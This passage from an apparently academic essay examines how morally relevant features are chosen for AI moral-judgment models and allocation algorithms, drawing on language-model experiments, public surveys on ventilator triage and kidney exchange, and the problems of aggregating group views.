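The second approach starts from stories in ordinary language. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) uses 148 scenarios about breaking a rule. In one group, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The other scenarios are about jumping a queue or cannonballing into a pool at a summer camp.

The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, all the scenarios in a group and asked which pieces of information mattered most for judging whether the action was acceptable. For the property cases, one feature it named was whether anyone had threatened Hank's family. GPT-4 then chose a format for each feature, such as yes or no, and filled in the values for every scenario. The researchers used linear regression to estimate the weights from people's judgements.

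The model matched 83.3% of people's verdicts with features named by GPT-4 and 84.1% with features from psychologists' theories. That is a difference of about one scenario in 148, although the two lists of features only partly overlapped. GPT-4 did equally well when asked for verdicts directly, averaging 84.3%, but it was much worse at predicting the share of people who would find an action acceptable. Its estimates were off by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the model built on its features.

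Kwon and colleagues also found that a more accurate feature can make predictions worse. People often overestimated the cost of repairing damage, while GPT-4's estimates were close to the real cost. But people judged Hank by what they believed the damage would cost, so accurate estimates were less useful for predicting their judgements. People's moral judgements may rest on factual mistakes, which is another reason not to treat predictive success as a test of moral relevance.

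People made several of the important decisions here too. The prompt limited GPT-4 to information it could find in the scenarios or infer from them. GPT-4 found the threat to Hank's family because psychologists had written it into some of the scenarios, thinking it might matter.

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying. It grouped the scenarios by how 101 participants had judged them, then used language models to describe what each group had in common as yes-or-no features. The resulting system, COMETH, matched the majority's verdict about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it about 30% of the time when asked directly. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would match about 33% of the time, so the comparison makes COMETH look better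 than it is.

In the researchers' own worked example, the features recorded for the scenario "a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night" include "late at night", "rural barn" and "armed attacker". The scenario does not describe the stranger as armed or attacking anyone. The system added a fact that would excuse the farmer, then correctly placed the scenario in a group that most participants supported. An accuracy check would have counted this as a success.

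### Can models tell what matters in a messy story?

Finding the relevant features is easier in short moral scenarios than in real life. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues point out in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that writers leave out most irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that signal what is at stake. The writer has therefore done much of the feature selection before a model reads the story.

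The researchers tested six language models on 12 published scenarios and then on 12 new ones with less loaded wording and more irrelevant detail. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers and judged, among other things, which better identified the morally important features. The researchers turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so the sigmoid of a model's score is the chance that its answer beats a lay person's.

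| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from lay people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference from lay people | 45% |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 and o1, did not differ clearly from lay people on the new scenarios. The lay answers set a fairly high standard because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, perhaps because they have no special skill at this or because the judges did not recognise it. The experiment measures which list of features readers find better, and readers, like designers, can overlook a consideration.

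These models are now old. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios. Each model listed a scenario's morally relevant features, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, an unrelated anecdote or an old chat. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed similar. The average similarity between lists was 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

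This is good evidence that newer models are not easily distracted when they list features, but it does not show that the lists are right. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic answer every time would appear perfectly stable. A model that always overlooked disability would be just as stable.

A stable list of features also does not guarantee a stable decision. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, morally irrelevant anecdotes before moral questions. Some anecdotes were pleasant and others were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. When a question had a clearly right answer, unpleasant anecdotes made Llama 3.2, a small open model, less likely to choose it, by 30 percentage points on average. Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same anecdotes and found little change in the features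 that models listed. Shaw and colleagues tested older and mostly much smaller models, which may explain the difference. But a model could also list the same features each time and weigh them differently, so researchers should test the two steps separately.

### Is an automatic list more neutral?

Automatic discovery is arguably fairer than a list drawn up by a few designers, because its procedure is public, other researchers can repeat it, and nobody can quietly leave out a feature they dislike. This is an advantage over the Moral Machine designers' own ranking of characters by "social value".

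But a procedure that favors no feature in advance can still have a morally loaded goal. Agrawal and colleagues' method looks for whatever improves predictions, whether it reflects a prejudice or a principle. A language model's suggestions depend on the text it learned from, its developers' later training and the wording of the question. Different models trained on similar text may also omit the same features.

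Kierans, Dutt and colleagues call the task of identifying morally relevant features "the feature problem" in *Position*, their August 2026 paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI. They argue that Kwon and colleagues' method works in controlled settings but does not generalise to new situations, and that existing tests cover only the features their designers anticipated. The first criticism now seems too strong, because current models can list plausible features for a thousand varied cases. The second still holds, since nobody has an independent standard for deciding whether such a list is complete.

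Kierans and colleagues hope that formal descriptions of moral theories will help, because many theories specify which facts matter. But the theories disagree about which facts those are. A utilitarian needs to know how much harm each person would suffer, while a follower of Kant also needs to know whether someone is being used merely as a means. Someone would still have to choose a theory or decide how to combine several.

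The best case for automatic discovery is that an algorithm can propose considerations that designers missed, which people can then accept or reject. This case doesn't depend on the algorithm being neutral. Kwon and colleagues make a modest version of it when they suggest that features GPT-4 named but psychologists had not could inspire new theories. The method based on errors can also make useful proposals, as the pattern involving children and adults at a red light shows.

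Language models can also identify facts that a dilemma leaves out. In the 2025 experiments, Kilov and colleagues also had readers judge which answer better identified missing information. Four of the six models beat lay people on the published scenarios, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so again on the new ones, even though it was worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. A model given the Moral Machine's dilemmas could point out that they don't explain why the brakes failed. Researchers could then vary the cause in new dilemmas to find out whether people care about it.

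This use of algorithms leaves the moral decision with people and gives them a longer list of features to consider. They may still defer to a confident suggestion, so it would help to ask for their own features before showing them the algorithm's. Mistakes also do less harm at this stage. A reader who sees "armed attacker" mistakenly included in a list of proposed features can check the story and cross that feature out, whereas COMETH used it to predict what people would think of the shooting.

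## Who should choose the features?

If people are to accept or reject proposed features, someone has to choose those people. Several research groups have asked members of the public which features should count in medicine, and the answers depend a good deal on how the groups asked.

### What the public says

Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, ran two surveys in Britain during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 they asked 525 people to imagine a hospital without enough ventilators. Participants typed in five features that doctors should consider when choosing between patients, and five that it would be wrong to consider.

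Most people named age (81%), general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%) as relevant. Fewer named dependents (36%) or the severity of symptoms (31%). The features people most often said doctors should ignore were race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%). Some (19%) thought it would be wrong to consider age. Ten people refused to name any relevant feature, and five of them said that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory.

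The high figure for age may overstate support for including age in the model. The instructions used age as an example, which probably put it in people's minds. When participants explained why age mattered, 64% of their explanations were about medical facts such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. Many of these participants might have accepted a model that used those facts instead of age.

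In November and December 2020, Chan and colleagues asked another 505 people to rate 30 features taken from the first survey. Ratings ran from +3 (strongly in favour of giving the patient a ventilator) to −3 (strongly against), and 0 meant that the feature should not count. Large majorities favoured patients who were pregnant (86%) or had waited a long time (84%). The features with the lowest average ratings were committing a violent crime in the past, which 46% counted against the patient, and catching the virus by taking needless risks, which 44% counted against the patient. More than three quarters gave a 0 to being female and to belonging to a racial minority.

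About half of the participants (51%) counted a low chance of survival against a patient, as most official guidelines would, but 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they wanted to help whoever was worst off.

In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) used a third way of asking. They chose the features themselves and showed 763 people in Britain pairs of patients who usually differed in only one feature. Participants could treat either patient or toss a coin.

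| Feature | Named as relevant without prompting | Rated from −3 to +3 | Choice between two patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 81% | 21% against the older patient | 71–79% chose the younger, if the gap was 16 years or more |
| Dependents | 36% | 57% in favour | 80% chose a parent of three young children |
| Disability | 3% | 20% against | 74% chose a patient with no disability over one with a profound learning disability |
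| Race | 4% | Over 75% neutral | 66% tossed a coin |
| Pregnancy | 3% | 86% in favour | Not asked |

Open questions can miss features that people support. Hardly anyone thought of pregnancy, yet it was among the most widely supported features once researchers mentioned it. A researcher who asks only whether age should matter will also miss that people who say "yes" would use it in opposite directions. In the ratings, being older counted slightly in a patient's favour on average (+0.47), but in the paired choices a clear majority saved the younger patient, even though both patients had the same chance of survival and life expectancy.

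The results for disability are the most worrying. Only a fifth of people who rated disability as a feature would count it against a patient, but three quarters chose the other patient over the one with the profound learning disability. The questions described different disabilities, and in Wilkinson and colleagues' other three disability scenarios, about as many people chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient. Still, Chan and colleagues warn that people who gave a neutral rating might decide against a disabled patient if they had to choose. The public may approve a list of features but be unwilling to apply it.

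### From a hundred people's suggestions to three features

Researchers who ask the public still have to turn the answers into a feature set. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) documents every step. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm works out who swaps with whom.

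Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people recruited online to name four features that a kidney policy should take into account and four that it should not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded features that the American exchange already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
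| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

All eight categories had more supporters than opponents. The researchers kept the top three and dropped the rest, including dependents and criminal record, because support fell sharply after the third. They point out that the counts reflect what came to people's minds, and that 30 people might have accepted criminal record as a feature if asked about it directly.

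Another reasonable ranking rule would have produced a different list. If the researchers had ranked the categories by the ratio of supporters to opponents, attitude would have come first and general health would have dropped from third to fifth. That rule is probably worse, because the ranking would rest on very few answers, but the hundred participants didn't choose either rule.

Using fewer features also meant fewer comparisons to judge. The researchers gave each feature two values: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Three such features make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, so each of the 289 people in the next survey could judge every pair. Eight features would have made 256 possible patients and 32,640 pairs. Keeping the survey short is a good reason to limit the features, but it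 has no bearing on whether dependents matter morally.

The researchers used the 289 people's choices to calculate a score for each of the eight kinds of patient. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had not had cancer came first, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer came last. The researchers used these scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

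Suppose two patients have blood type B and donors with type A, while a third has type A and a donor with type B. The third patient can swap donors with either of the other two, so one of those two must go without a transplant. An ordinary algorithm would choose between them arbitrarily, while the adapted one chooses the patient with the higher score. The adapted algorithm would never give up two transplants to help one favoured patient.

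The adapted algorithm used the scores only to break ties, but over five simulated years it found a match for the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as for the bottom-ranked kind. The original and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients overall. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) that kept the same order, the results barely changed. In this system, the exact weights mattered far less than the ranking of patients. Adding or dropping a feature can change that ranking, so the decision to leave out dependents may have had more effect than any refinement of the weights could have.

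Freedman and colleagues present their work as a demonstration and advise against using these scores for real patients. They write that a real exchange would need input from doctors, patients, donors and policymakers.

### The same word for different features

A tally of suggestions can count different features as one, because people may mean different things by the same word. The 20 Americans interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* often meant different things by "dependents." Some thought a patient with three dependents had a stronger claim than a patient with one. Others cared only whether a patient had any, and one of them said the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if either the dependents or the patient were young.

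Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached around five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two would have counted age only against patients who were much older than the others. Many also ignored a feature they considered relevant if the two patients differed only slightly on it.

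They also disagreed about which features were relevant. Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting, but they were divided on criminal record, obesity and past drinking or smoking. Among those who agreed that past habits should count, some used them to predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others wanted to hold the patient accountable. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the conversation, in some cases about whether a feature was relevant.

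Twenty volunteers from an online panel are enough to show that a shared label can cover several features with different moral reasons behind them, but not how common each view is. Someone has to notice these differences before fitting one weight to all the features.

### Researchers, professionals and lawmakers

Researchers usually choose the features at present. They know which features a survey can present clearly and a model can estimate, and they have to make many of the coding decisions anyway. But nobody has authorised them to decide who gets a kidney, and a feature can end up on the list because it is easy to measure. This objection also applies to existing practice. Freedman and colleagues report that in most working kidney exchanges a committee sets priorities case by case, often without much transparency.

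Ethicists and lawyers are better placed to spot hidden assumptions, for example that "age" may be standing in for prognosis, and lawyers know what the law forbids hospitals to do. But they disagree with one another. In 2020 the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, told its members not to base decisions about ventilators on age, but according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the Intensive Care Society advised that in an extreme shortage age might be relevant to whether a patient would benefit. Medical training is also of limited use. Freedman and colleagues doubt that it helps anyone judge how much a patient's small children should matter.

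Professionals can also miss what other people see. The British Medical Association gave priority to workers in essential services such as transport, electricity and water. Chan and colleagues suggest that public support for patients with dependents could justify treating care for children and elderly relatives as an essential service. A committee of doctors and ethicists could have thought of this but seems not to have.

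Awad and colleagues want experts to decide once they know what the public thinks. They divide the work among four groups. Engineers explain what a machine can do, and scholars in the humanities look for hidden moral hazards and propose how the machine should behave. Behavioural scientists measure what the public expects. Regulators then monitor the machines in use and put pressure on manufacturers.

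This approach protects minorities better than a referendum would. Its weakness is that the behavioural scientists, who are supposed only to measure public opinion, also decide which features the public can express a view on, because they design the survey.

Legislators have the strongest claim to authority, because voters can remove them, they debate in public and courts can overturn what they decide. Germany's parliament, for example, prohibited self-driving cars from weighing people by personal characteristics. But politicians can avoid painful decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in spring 2020 British health officials apparently rejected a draft national guideline that would have scored patients by age, frailty and other illnesses, and that the National Health Service never issued an official one. If hospitals had run out of ventilators, doctors would have had to choose the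 features themselves, with only the advice of professional bodies. Statutes are also too slow and too general to settle details such as how to count dependents.

### The public and the people affected

The argument for asking the general public is that the public pays for hospitals and anyone may need one. Chan and colleagues add that people will lose trust in doctors whose rules depart too far from ordinary moral standards. Neither they nor Wilkinson and colleagues think a survey can settle what is right, since the public may misunderstand the facts or support a feature that there are strong reasons to exclude.

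Which public one asks also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues list a dozen earlier studies of attitudes to triage. Participants in a public consultation in Minnesota rejected life expectancy as a basis for rationing ventilators, as did people at town hall meetings in Canada. Maryland residents, however, wanted long-term survival to count. These differences may reflect local values or how the organisers ran the meetings.

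One remedy is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who hear evidence and debate before they decide. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* recommends combining such assemblies with interviews, partly because some of the study's participants revised their views as they talked. Neither of the British surveys gave people arguments for and against a feature. An assembly would, but whoever chooses its evidence and speakers can influence the list much as a survey designer can.

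People whom a system will affect directly have a different kind of claim. They know things that others do not, such as what years of dialysis are like, and they will have to live with the result. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues involved such people in designing an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A fifth of these organisations had been receiving 70% of the donations, often because the charity's staff chose recipients by convenience.

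The features came from earlier interviews in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and others described what a fair allocation would be. The researchers kept the considerations that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. These included the distance between donor and recipient, the poverty rate and the time since the last donation.

Over the following year, 23 participants helped build the algorithm. They compared pairs of possible recipients, from which a computer estimated weights, and they could also write their own scoring rule. Those who did both then chose the version that represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With ten recipients, the first in each ranking gets nine points, the second eight, and the last none, and the recipient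 with the most points in total comes first. In a test on past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

This is the best example so far of stakeholders influencing the features of a working system, but their influence was limited. The researchers made the final selection, and they could only include considerations for which good records existed. The people who eat the food took part in the earlier interviews but did not build models. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that they generally knew little about how deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

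Both limits are common. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people on particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. Many used stand-ins for the people affected. Some critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people may only select or evaluate options that someone else has defined. The millions of visitors to the Moral Machine participated only in this way.

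The people affected also have interests of their own. A patient who has waited nine years for a kidney gains if waiting time counts, and a parent gains if dependents count. Their views still have value, but a panel of long-waiting patients would be poorly placed to judge how much waiting time should matter. Some of the people with the most at stake in kidney allocation cannot help choose the features because they are not ill yet.

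### When a majority chooses a list that nobody wants

A group with the right members must still combine their views. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol are choosing the features of a kidney model. Ana wants age and prognosis, Ben wants age and dependents, and Carol wants prognosis and dependents. Each thinks it would be wrong to count the remaining feature. If they vote on one feature at a time, each feature wins by two votes to one, and the model will use all three even though each person objects to one of them.

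This may be an acceptable compromise, since each feature on the list has the support of two of the three people. It is harder to defend when a person's views about different features depend on each other. Carol might reject age because she thinks prognosis already covers everything important about it. To her, a model with both features counts the same fact twice, but she can't explain this in a vote on age alone.

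They could vote on whole lists instead. Suppose each of them cares more about excluding a feature they object to than about including one they want. Three of the possible votes would go as follows.

| Choice | Ana | Ben | Carol | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features, or age alone | Age alone | Age alone | All three | Age alone |
| Age alone, or age and prognosis | Age and prognosis | Age alone | Age and prognosis | Age and prognosis |
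| Age and prognosis, or all three features | Age and prognosis | All three | All three | All three |

The results form a cycle. Age alone beats the full list, age with prognosis beats age alone, and the full list beats age with prognosis. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles of this kind in 1785. If the group stops after two votes, the list it chooses depends on which vote came first, so whoever sets the agenda has a good deal of power over the features.

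Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. If every feature needed unanimous support, the three would have an empty list and have to choose patients at random. In Chan and colleagues' ratings, a two-thirds requirement would keep pregnancy and waiting time but exclude dependents, which a simple majority would include. Someone has to set the requirement, and a person who knew the ratings could set it to get the list they wanted.

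The group could also give up on a common list and let each person keep their own features. Their models would then vote on the patients, as in the food charity's algorithm. This can change the decision. Suppose everyone gives 2 points for being younger, 2 for a better prognosis and 3 for having dependents, but counts only the features on their own list. The first patient is younger and has the better prognosis, and the second has dependents.

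| Model | First patient | Second patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 4 | 3 | First |
| Ana's | 4 | 0 | First |
| Ben's | 2 | 3 | Second |
| Carol's | 2 | 3 | Second |

A single model with the combined list gives the kidney to the first patient, while a vote among the three personal models gives it to the second. Separate models reflect what each person thinks is relevant, and they can include the thresholds people described in the kidney interviews. This is the best argument for using separate models, and it is a strong one for a small group with plenty of time.

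Personal models also need more data from each person than most surveys collect. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions, so participants may have changed how they decided from one session to the next. A personal model based on a single session may reflect only how the person reasoned that day. A hospital that relied on hundreds of such models would also find it hard to tell a patient why someone else got the kidney.

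Separate models do not keep out prejudice either. Wilkinson and colleagues asked participants to choose between a white British patient and a Black Caribbean patient with a similar chance of survival, and 34% picked one instead of tossing a coin. Some may have wanted to make up for the pandemic's heavier toll on Black patients, but a model of their choices would still use race unless someone had excluded it beforehand.

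### Dividing the work

No single group is a good choice for the whole task, so it would be sensible to divide it. The law would first exclude features such as race and gender, so that no majority could bring them back. The public, including patients, would then propose features, once in answer to an open question and again after seeing other people's suggestions, so that something like pregnancy was not missed. The designers would make the final list and publish their reasons and every proposal they had rejected.

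Publishing how features were chosen is useful even when readers cannot change the result. Freedman and colleagues printed their counts, so anyone can see that they dropped dependents as a feature although 18 people had proposed it and only five had opposed it. If a hospital published only its final formula, readers could not see such decisions.

The arrangement leaves much unsettled, because legal exclusions deal with features that most people already reject and often give no guidance on the ones that divide people, such as dependents, drinking and criminal record. An exclusion can also go against strong public support, as a ban on using age would, since 81% named it as relevant. If the law permits age, the designers must still decide what to do about the 19% who thought it wrong.

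Designers also decide how to turn the topics that the public proposes into coded features. In Chan and colleagues' first survey, about 5% of people thought that criminal history should count and about 5% thought that it should not. The researchers guessed that the two groups had different crimes in mind, so they split the topic into two features, violent and non-violent crime, for the second survey. In that survey, 46% thought that a violent crime should count against a patient, but only 21% thought that a non-violent crime should. Designers could reduce the risk of misinterpreting people's proposals by showing them the coded features and asking whether these are what they meant.

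The largest gap is that publishing reasons does not give anyone the power to reject them. A mother on a kidney waiting list might read why the designers left out whether a patient has dependents and find the explanation poor. Unless a regulator or a hospital board can send the feature list back, she can only complain. Such a body would also need a rule for features on which people remain divided. Leaving out a disputed feature gives one side what it wanted, even though it may look cautious.

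Designers could at least tell that body how much its decision matters by running the system with and without the disputed feature. If nearly the same patients get kidneys either way, the disagreement matters less than it seemed. If not, the comparison shows who gains and who loses. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the scores made little difference to patients who were easy to match. They mattered mostly to the patients who are hardest to match, those with blood type O and those whose donors had type AB. A panel that chose the features without any of these patients would leave out the people with the most at stake.
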